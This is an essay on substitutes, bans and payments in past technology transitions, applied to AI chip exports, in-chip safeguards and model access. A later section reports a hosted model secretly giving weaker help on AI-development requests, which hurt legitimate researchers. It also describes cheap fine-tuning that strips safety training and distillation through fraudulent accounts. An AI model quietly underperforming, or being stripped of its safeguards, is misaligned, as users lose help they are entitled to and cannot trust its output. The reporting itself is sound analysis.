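Payments for destroying a pollutant can also encourage companies to produce more of it. Factories that make HCFC-22, a transitional substitute, also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas more than ten thousand times as strong as carbon dioxide. Under a separate climate treaty, older factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, and China wanted newer ones to qualify too. In DuPont's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, McFarland (2007) warned that the credits were worth more than the HCFC-22 itself, so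 companies might build factories mainly to earn them. Governments are still trying to explain why atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 do not match what countries report.

The main long-term replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Most are weaker greenhouse gases than the CFCs they replaced. By 2016, however, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, partly because the treaty was phasing out the alternatives and more people were buying air conditioners. That October, the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions were on course to nearly triple between 2020 and 2050.

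CFCs were themselves introduced as a safe alternative to refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. Each new chemical solved a known problem but created one that nobody had been looking for, and it gave its makers a product to defend. In 1990 DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that users could do without HCFCs, which damaged ozone less than CFCs but still damaged it. The company later supported phasing out HFCs, when it was already developing replacements for them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager explaining that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

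### Reactors that ran on bomb material

Many research reactors built in the 1960s and 1970s used highly enriched uranium, often about 93 percent uranium-235. It gave scientists an intense supply of neutrons from a small core, but a thief or a government could also use it in a bomb without enriching it further. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert these reactors to fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, the usual limit for low-enriched uranium. Fuel just under that limit has already been through most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, so the change protects mainly against people who have no enrichment plant.

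A converted reactor needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 as before, so when enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 percent, fuel plates of the same size must hold about 4.7 times as much uranium. Fuels of the 1970s could not hold that much. Engineers developed a uranium-silicon fuel with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, about three times as dense as the fuels in common use, and American regulators approved it in 1988. It suits most research reactors, but the most powerful ones need a denser mixture of uranium and molybdenum. That mixture has proved hard to make and to keep from swelling.

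From 1986, American regulators required university reactors to convert from highly enriched fuel to safer, low-enriched fuel, but only once a suitable fuel existed and the federal government paid for the conversion. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only to operators who could not yet use the safer fuel and who promised to switch when they could. The operators of the Dutch reactor at Petten agreed to convert it after the law put their American supply at risk. The operators of a new German reactor near Munich chose highly enriched fuel anyway, bought it from Russia and started the reactor in 2004.

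By the early 2020s the American programme counted about 70 conversions, or more than 100 reactors and isotope plants including closures. The closures are weak evidence of the substitute's effect, since many old reactors would have shut anyway. The IAEA has helped 21 countries convert reactors or send highly enriched uranium back to its supplier. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* (2021) lists Nigeria, in December 2018, as the agency's most recent conversion at the time. Several of the most powerful reactors in the United States and Europe still use highly enriched fuel, and Russia has converted few of its own reactors.

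Medical isotopes are a better test of what a ban adds. Hospitals scan hearts and bones with technetium-99m, which comes from molybdenum-99. Producers make molybdenum-99 by putting small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a reactor and then dissolving them. Targets of low-enriched uranium work, but they need about five times as much uranium for the same output, so they leave more waste and the plant has to change its chemistry. Argentina switched to them in 2002, which showed that the method worked. The largest producers, in Canada, Europe and South Africa, had little reason to follow quickly, because hospitals received the same product and would not pay more for it.

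The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 banned exports of highly enriched uranium for making medical isotopes, starting seven years after it became law. Officials could postpone the ban if patients might face shortages. The act also supported new American producers that did not use highly enriched uranium, and from 2013 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without it. The government postponed the ban, which took effect in January 2022 after the energy and health secretaries certified that supplies were sufficient. By 2023 the main Western producers had all stopped using highly enriched uranium to make medical isotopes.

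These histories roughly separate the two effects. For isotopes, the substitute had worked for a decade before the law, and large producers mostly kept to the old method, although South Africa had begun to change. The deadline and the payments therefore seem to explain much of the switch. Operators of the most powerful reactors faced the same export rules as everyone else but had no suitable fuel, and they did not convert. A stricter ban could have shut those reactors down, but no government wanted that, so nobody knows whether a ban would have led to the denser fuel sooner.

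### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons faced late wages or unemployment. According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments most feared that Iran and North Korea would hire them. Among other programmes, the US State Department helped run science centres in Moscow and Kiev that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their knowledge (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

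*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) examined whether the grants worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists with relevant skills. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. If the sample was close to random, the true share was probably between 17 and 23 percent. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say they would consider such work.

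Scientists who said they would consider a job would not necessarily have taken it. One with a family in Russia might like the idea of a foreign salary but never leave. But some who were tempted may have kept quiet because the question concerned something close to treason, and grant holders had a particular reason to give the answer their sponsors wanted.

Grants also did not go to scientists at random. Scientists usually needed a good proposal and some contact with foreign colleagues to win one, and those who had both may have been less interested in working for North Korea to begin with, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. If the centres had instead picked the poorest scientists with the most dangerous skills, the grants would look less effective than they were. GAO auditors found in 2007 that more than half of the scientists paid by a related Energy Department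 programme had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, so some of the money went to people who had no such knowledge to sell.

There is little evidence of what scientists actually did. A Pentagon adviser said in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. The same article recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. Even individual cases are hard to settle. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Danilenko, who had spent three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute and denied helping Iran's nuclear programme.

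Asking scientists whether they would move abroad also fails to measure the knowledge they pass on at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem had shifted from emigration to the training of foreigners inside Russia. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A scientist with a Western grant could teach such a course and still truthfully say they would not move to Tehran.

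The survey measured willingness, but the danger depends on how many people a weapons programme needs. If 5,000 scientists have critical knowledge and grants reduce the share who would sell it from 20 to 10 percent, the number of willing sellers falls from 1,000 to 500, which is still far more than a secret programme would want to hire. The grants help most if buyers struggle to find the right people and get them out of the country, because having fewer willing scientists then makes the search longer. Payments can also stop while scientists still have the knowledge. Russia left the Moscow centre's programme in 2015.

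### Substitute, rule and payment

The cases become more informative when divided into episodes in which one element was missing.

| Episode | Substitute that did the job | Rule against the old option | Payment for switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC sprays in the United States, late 1970s | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Nearly all switched |
| CFC sprays in most of Europe, same years | Yes | No ban | No | Sales continued |
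| Refrigerants, 1981–1985 | Candidates only | No | No | Research stopped |
| Refrigerants after 1987 | Developed under the rule | Yes | Higher prices; the fund | Phase-out |
| Isotopes, 2002–2012 | Yes, at higher cost | Conditional | No | Most large producers waited |
| Isotopes after 2012 | Yes | Yes, with a deadline | Yes | Main Western producers switched |
| Most powerful research reactors | Not yet | Conditional | Yes | Little change |
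| Soviet weapons scientists | Partly | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes | Fewer say they would go |

We cannot conclude from a handful of cases that all three elements are always necessary, and most of them are well known because they went fairly well. In these cases, though, a substitute that cost more than the old product did not spread far until a rule or a payment made up the difference. Such a rule punished people who stayed with the old product and also assured those who switched that competitors could not undercut them, which is why DuPont could support a ban on its own product. A government giving up a weapons programme seldom gets an equivalent assurance about its rivals.

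The switch also has to be more complete for some technologies than for others. The ozone layer can recover while a small amount of CFC use continues, because the damage depends on the total. The danger from highly enriched uranium does not fall in proportion to its use, because one poorly guarded store may hold enough for a bomb. Weapons knowledge allows even fewer exceptions, since the plans that one metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, took from Urenco ended up in four countries.

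## Sharing and selling computing power for AI

Developers of artificial intelligence need huge amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run their models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Many buyers are companies that, like DuPont, mainly want to make money. Others are governments that may want advanced AI for their armed forces or do not want to depend on a rival for it. The United States sells chips to some of these buyers and withholds them from others, and a few writers have proposed making the supply part of a bargain like the nuclear one.

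### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's offer to AI. Member countries would hold frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to common safety standards at home. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would coordinate controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems.

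In the rule b + d − c > p × s, the proposal's shared benefits raise s (the value of the offer) and its export controls raise c (the cost of building). Both changes give the recipient less reason to build. Atoms for Peace also raised s, but it often lowered c.

A central body would set the standards and national governments would enforce them, and inspections and reviews by other members would check their work. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its chips and models. O'Keefe thought this threat was strong because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.

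O'Keefe also recognised that the bargain could fail if a country joined, collected compute and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then left and kept them. Of the benefits he lists, a supplier can withdraw subsidised use of a model or reserved capacity for running one, but it cannot take back the skills of people it has trained.

### Reasons for sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares three things that rich countries could share: resources for developing AI, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. The reasons it gives for sharing are economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to shape their own technology, and the foreign-policy interests of the leading AI states.

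These reasons favour different offers. A country that wants to shape its own technology would rather own chips than rent them, while a supplier that wants leverage would rather rent them out, because it can later cut off access. Dennis and colleagues point out that using benefits to pressure recipients looks like a danger from the country's point of view and may look like an advantage from the supplier's.

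They advise starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. This may do a lot of good, but it would rarely prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates also trying to reach the frontier. For nearly every other country, c is so high that the country would stay out with or without an offer.

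### No weapons-grade compute

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author looked at whether the logic of Atoms for Peace carries over to AI. They object that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium and that verifying the safety of an advanced system is currently very difficult. An inspector can measure whether uranium is at 4 percent or 90 percent. Nothing comparable separates safe compute from dangerous compute, as a simple calculation shows. The compute that goes into training a model is

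Operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job uses perhaps 40 percent of that. For 32,000 chips over 90 days, this gives

32,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 10^26 operations

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size. The formula doesn't account for the model's purpose. The same chips could spend the 90 days training a translation system or a model that finds security flaws in software, and could run either one afterwards.

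A supplier can still limit the number of chips, on the theory that only very large training runs produce dangerous models. But such a limit becomes less effective over time, unlike a limit on uranium. The amount of highly enriched uranium in a basic bomb has stayed about the same for decades, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the requirement halves every year (an invented rate), a model that needs 32,000 chips today will need 8,000 in two years and 4,000 in three. A buyer could then train a dangerous model with a number of chips that seemed safe when the supplier delivered them.

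Hatz and the co-author would rather base the threshold on the model's abilities. Under "if-then commitments", developers could continue until tests showed a dangerous capability that the parties had agreed on, which would trigger agreed restrictions. This answers the objection about weapons-grade compute better than the one about verification, because outsiders would still have to trust the tests and know that the developer had submitted its most capable model.

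### Owning, renting and sharing

A supplier can also control compute through the terms of supply. Its main options are to sell chips outright, have its own companies run data centres abroad, or build a cluster that several countries share.

| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | Who can see its use | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Nobody, for chips already delivered | The owner | How to run a large cluster and train models on it |
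| Data centre abroad run by the supplier's firms | The operator, or the operator's government | The operator sees who rents how much, but often not for what | How to train models, if it runs its own code |
| Shared international cluster | The governing body, or the host country | The cluster's staff, as far as the members allow | How to train models, and how to run the cluster if it sends staff |

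Selling chips outright is more like selling an enrichment plant than delivering fuel, because the buyer decides what to make with them and keeps them if it falls out with the seller. Cutting off supply therefore harms the buyer only gradually, as its chips age. If a buyer normally replaces a fifth of its original chips each year, it still has 80 percent of them one year after a cut-off and 40 percent after three, although by then competitors will have better ones.

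If the supplier's firms run the data centre, they can close a customer's account within hours. They can also see when a customer uses 5,000 chips for two months, which looks like a training run, but privacy rules and encryption may prevent them from knowing what the customer trained. The host government could seize the data centre, just as Saudi Arabia could seize the "black box" enrichment plant under discussion there. The seized chips would work until the government ran short of spare parts.

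A shared computing cluster most resembles Eurodif, the jointly owned uranium enrichment venture. European governments already share supercomputers for science in a similar way, though members do not have to give up their own AI work. The location of such a cluster matters a great deal, as Iran's experience with Eurodif showed.

Unlike reactor fuel, computing power also helps recipients build skills. Anyone who trains models, even on rented chips, learns how to train them, which is the scarcest skill in the field. A supplier can prevent this only by restricting customers to finished models.

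### Safeguards inside the chip

Under several proposals, AI chips would have a built-in counterpart to nuclear safeguards, so that a supplier could continue some monitoring of the chips it has sold.

The simplest is a location check. A computer at a known site sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from that site. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one.

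A more ambitious design would have the chip keep signed records of its work. Inspectors could compare these with what the owner had declared without seeing the model itself, much as they compare a reactor's fuel accounts with its output. A third idea is to make a sold chip more like leased fuel by giving it a licence that expires, so that the chip slows down or stops unless the supplier sends a new code.

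Location checks are the closest to being used. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers track where their chips are. O'Keefe called controls on how chips are used more speculative, and wrote that nobody yet knew how well they would withstand a well-resourced adversary. A government that owns thousands of chips, for example, can spare some to take apart.

The recipient also has to accept the controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied installing. An off-switch gives the supplier leverage, but it can also drive away the customers the supplier most wants to influence, because it raises L, the recipient's loss if supply fails, in the formula p × s − (1 − p) × L. Suppose that s = 10, p = 0.8 and a country's own chip programme is worth 7 to it. If a cut-off would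 only stop future deliveries and L = 2, the offer is worth 7.6 and the country buys. If a cut-off would also shut down the chips the country already has and L = 10, the offer is worth 6 and the country builds its own.

### The argument over sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the restrictions for years. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him saying in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". On this view, Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will earn less and so have less to spend on catching up.

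The main reply, from the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, is that selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, gives it high-end compute it would not otherwise have and so helps it build frontier models.

Both effects could be real. If so, the balance depends on how much imports slow China's chip industry and on which years matter. In the invented example below, China's own chips supply 100 units of new compute in the first year, and imports add 60 units a year.

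| Invented case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales; domestic output grows 50 percent a year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| Sales; domestic growth falls to 25 percent | 160 | 185 | 216 | 255 |
| Sales; domestic growth stays at 50 percent | 160 | 210 | 285 | 398 |

If imports slow domestic growth by that much, sales leave China with less new compute from the third year onwards, but if imports do not slow it, sales only add to China's total. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two years should oppose sales in either case, because sales give China more compute in those two years.

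### What China bought

American policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in July. Later that year, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved customers. The government began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also collected a 25 percent tariff by having the chips pass through the United States, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains.

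Government officials differed in how keen they were on the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Then Beijing held back most of the chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware). By early November about 600,000 were in storage there, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese officials had told companies in the summer that they could buy a limited number to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should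 prioritize Chinese chips for running models.

An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the earlier calculation gives a sense of these quantities.

| H200 chips | Number | Training runs of 10^26 operations every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Most that Beijing was expected to approve | Under 200,000 | About 6 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | About 19 |

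The figure for Hong Kong may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would pay for only a fraction of the 600,000 chips. The rest may have built up before that quarter, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than they were getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are the closest thing to a substitute product in this trade, but buying so many weakens the safeguard of limiting each card's performance. If each card did only a tenth of the work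 of an H200, 3 million would equal 300,000 H200s in raw operations, though large training runs lose efficiency when they are spread over many weak chips.

Meanwhile, Chinese chips grew to more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, although Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, named Huawei and Cambricon as the main winners from Beijing's push for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the Chinese share to rise much higher. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*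 (2026), although the company still trails Nvidia's best products.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason.

This record fits poorly with Huang's argument. The companies were willing to depend on American chips, but the government was not, and it could overrule them. Beijing let in some chips for training, where Chinese products are weakest, and tried to keep the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. It was aiming for the outcome in the bottom row of the invented table, where sales add compute without slowing the growth of the domestic chip industry.

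It does not show that export controls work better. Chinese chipmakers gained their market share while American controls and Chinese import limits were both keeping Nvidia out, and no study seems to separate the two effects. The controls may have done much to persuade Beijing that it needed its own chips. Hatz and the co-author feared this kind of effect when they warned that restrictions on hardware could deepen divisions and provoke an arms race. The H200 sales also lasted less than a year, which is too short to make anyone dependent on the chips.

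Distrust of the supplier probably played a part in Beijing's refusal. After the reversals of 2025, a Chinese official would have had good reason to put p well below 1. But China also wants a chip industry for its own sake, so b would be high even if supply were certain. In its offer, the United States never asked China to stop developing chips or frontier models, and hoped only that buyers would lose interest in building their own.

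### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this remote access as the easiest way around controls on physical exports. American officials closed much of this route on 19 November 2026 with a rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre they know will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

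Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. At 40 percent use, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

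The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, and it covers many ordinary business customers. Officials exempted systems that recommend products or videos, reasoning that these do not pose the same threat. Somebody has to check whether the exemption applies, because it depends on how a customer uses the chips, which is not evident from the chips themselves. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and linked sites count as one. Operators already serving a Chinese company above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that start later need one when they start.

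Such terms would be almost impossible to enforce on chips sold outright to the end user. When chips are rented, the operator can be held responsible, and the supplier can threaten to stop sending it chips.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which favours American-run data centres over local ones. Malaysian buyers have faced three American policies in under two years. President Biden's administration issued worldwide limits in January 2025, President Trump's administration announced in May that it would not enforce them, and the new licence requirement followed. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia, so buyers there may have another supplier.

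The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. Kessler's bureau had been hurrying H200 approvals through, but it issued a stricter rule that other parts of the government had drafted. In the 1960s, NASA, the State Department and the Pentagon had similar trouble agreeing on which rocket technology to offer Europe.

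### The Gulf and the American export programme

The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but do not make advanced chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run data centres. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Qatar followed a year later with a deal for tens of billions of dollars of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

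American conditions have changed what Gulf companies do. G42 agreed to phase out Chinese equipment around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The agreements have not stopped the Emirates from pursuing frontier AI, and may well help them do so. Each allotment of 35,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 90 days, because the GB300 is much faster than the chip in the earlier calculation. Like Taiwan in the 1970s, a Gulf state can accept the offer while building its own programme, though nobody has asked it to choose between the two.

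The wider American programme, which carries out an executive order from Trump on exporting American AI, has the same gap. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the centre of that name as the main gateway for these exports. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies to take part. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that each had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu. Deals that use them get faster export reviews and priority for referral to federal lenders.

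These conditions bind the sellers. A foreign buyer does not have to adopt safety rules for frontier AI or give up training its own, both of which Chips for Peace would require. Dennis and colleagues noted that Trump officials wanted to promote American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. The programme makes sense as an attempt to decide whose technology other countries use, but it is not designed to affect how dangerous that technology becomes.

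Even the AI exports programme's effect on market share is uncertain. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the deals would have happened regardless, the government gets little in return for its diplomacy and loans. Nobody appears to have estimated how many would have happened anyway, and the programme is too new for researchers to compare countries that bought packages with countries that did not.

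The requirement to offer a complete package at least creates some leverage. A customer that relies on American companies for its cloud, models and security updates would have trouble replacing them all at once, whereas one that buys only chips can run any model on them, including a Chinese one. On 30 November the Commerce Department opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering the rest of the package.

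## Access to AI models in place of building them

A supplier wary of selling chips can offer access to a finished model instead. The customer gets the model's abilities, so it has less reason to train its own, and it learns little about how to train one. In the rule b + d − c > p × s, access raises s and, at first sight, leaves c unchanged.

As with shared chips, most countries would not build frontier models whether or not they were offered access. Belfield (2024) projected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Offering access matters more for the few states and firms that could pay for this, and for a larger group that could train weaker models still useful to an army or an intelligence service.

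### Three ways to supply a model

With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's machines and customers send it requests over the internet. The supplier can also give the weights to one licensed operator in the recipient country, such as a state agency or a telecoms company, which runs the model for everyone else there. With open weights, anybody can download the model and run it.

| Form | What the supplier can monitor | What it can withdraw | What the recipient can alter | What the recipient can learn |
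|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and answers | Everything, within hours | Only what the supplier permits | How to use the model; its answers can also train another model |
| Licensed operator | What the operator reports or sealed hardware records | Updates; the weights only if the operator or the hardware cooperates | Anything, if the operator breaks its terms | How to run a large model and how its developer built it |
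| Open weights | Nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Everything, including the safeguards | The same as an operator, but for anyone |

A company that hosts an AI model can closely monitor how customers use it. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to look for misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

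Hosts often let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model, for less than $0.20. The same attack works on open weights, but a host can inspect the examples and close the account, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them in private.

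The licensed operator resembles the sealed enrichment plant under discussion in Saudi Arabia. Google already sells something similar, a version of its Gemini models that runs without an internet connection on servers in the customer's own building. A foreign government could not switch such a model off overnight. However, a thief who copies a set of weights can pass them to any number of people, whereas a country that seizes an enrichment plant gains only that plant. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had security that could stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing weights. If 30 countries each had an operator with a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one loss that year would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent.

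### Training a model on another model's answers

A customer can use a hosted model's answers to improve a model of its own, whereas nobody can learn to enrich uranium by burning reactor fuel. The customer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

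The Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a mid-sized open model in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length. Extensive trial and error on practice problems brought the model to 47 percent on a hard mathematics test. Training the same starting model on R1's answers brought it to 73 percent and took much less computing. DeepSeek added that surpassing the model that supplies the answers would probably still require stronger starting models and more trial and error.

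That same month OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which its terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. MiniMax conducted about 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Google reported a smaller campaign that month, with more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's reasoning.

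If the answers in the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the three companies collected roughly 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Developers train a frontier model on more than 10 trillion tokens before they refine it, so the answers would equal about 0.3 percent of that text. Distillation therefore saves a developer little of the computing needed to build a model, but some of the skill. Buying reactor fuel does nearly the reverse, because the buyer gets most of the enrichment work and almost none of the know-how.

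The disclosures come from competitors of the accused companies, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for stricter chip controls. They report the number of exchanges, which doesn't show how much the copies improved. All three Chinese companies were already training models, so access did not make them developers, but it probably lowered c for them.

Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help in Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. According to the document published with the model, it would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier models and give less effective help without telling the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). After protests, Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limit visible, but kept it, according to The Next Web (2026). Experts told The Next Web that Chinese developers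 might find it nearly impossible to speed up their own work with the model.

Under the limit, customers can use the service but can't get its help with building a replacement. The limit also affects people who are not trying to build a rival. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently. Will Brown, who leads research at the AI company Prime Intellect, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Customers who feel that way have another reason to want a model that nobody can restrict.

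### Firms that had a choice

Most companies that use AI would never have trained a frontier model, so their using one doesn't show that access replaced development. Apple is a better test, because it had the money and was already developing its own models. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, which Apple had judged the most capable foundation. The features would still run on Apple's devices and servers, so Apple is more like a licensed operator than an ordinary customer. Bloomberg had reported the previous November that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year and planned to replace Gemini once its own model was good enough. Access to Gemini has therefore replaced Apple's own model in its products, at least for now, but has not ended Apple's effort to build one.

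Microsoft had very good access to OpenAI's models, and its contract barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). The companies removed that ban in October 2025. Within weeks, Microsoft set up a team to build its own state-of-the-art models, even though it kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The ban seems to have held Microsoft back more than its access to OpenAI's models did.

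Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, yet it also trains its own models. For all three companies, as for DuPont, d is close to zero, and they build because b is large. A company with its own model does not have to pay a competitor or worry about that competitor's terms, and it can sell the model to others.

### What national programmes are for

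Foreign models meet some of governments' stated goals for national AI programmes better than others. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, wanted models that handle Southeast Asian languages well. It trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch in 2023. Later versions adapt open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This is probably the clearest case of a public programme that stopped training from scratch because another developer's model was good enough, though SEA-LION was never close to the frontier.

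In 2025, South Korea's government set up a competition to develop a domestic AI model. In January 2026, it eliminated the internet company Naver after a dispute over a component that Naver had taken from Alibaba's open Qwen model. An open model could not meet the government's aim, because part of that aim was to have the model built in South Korea.

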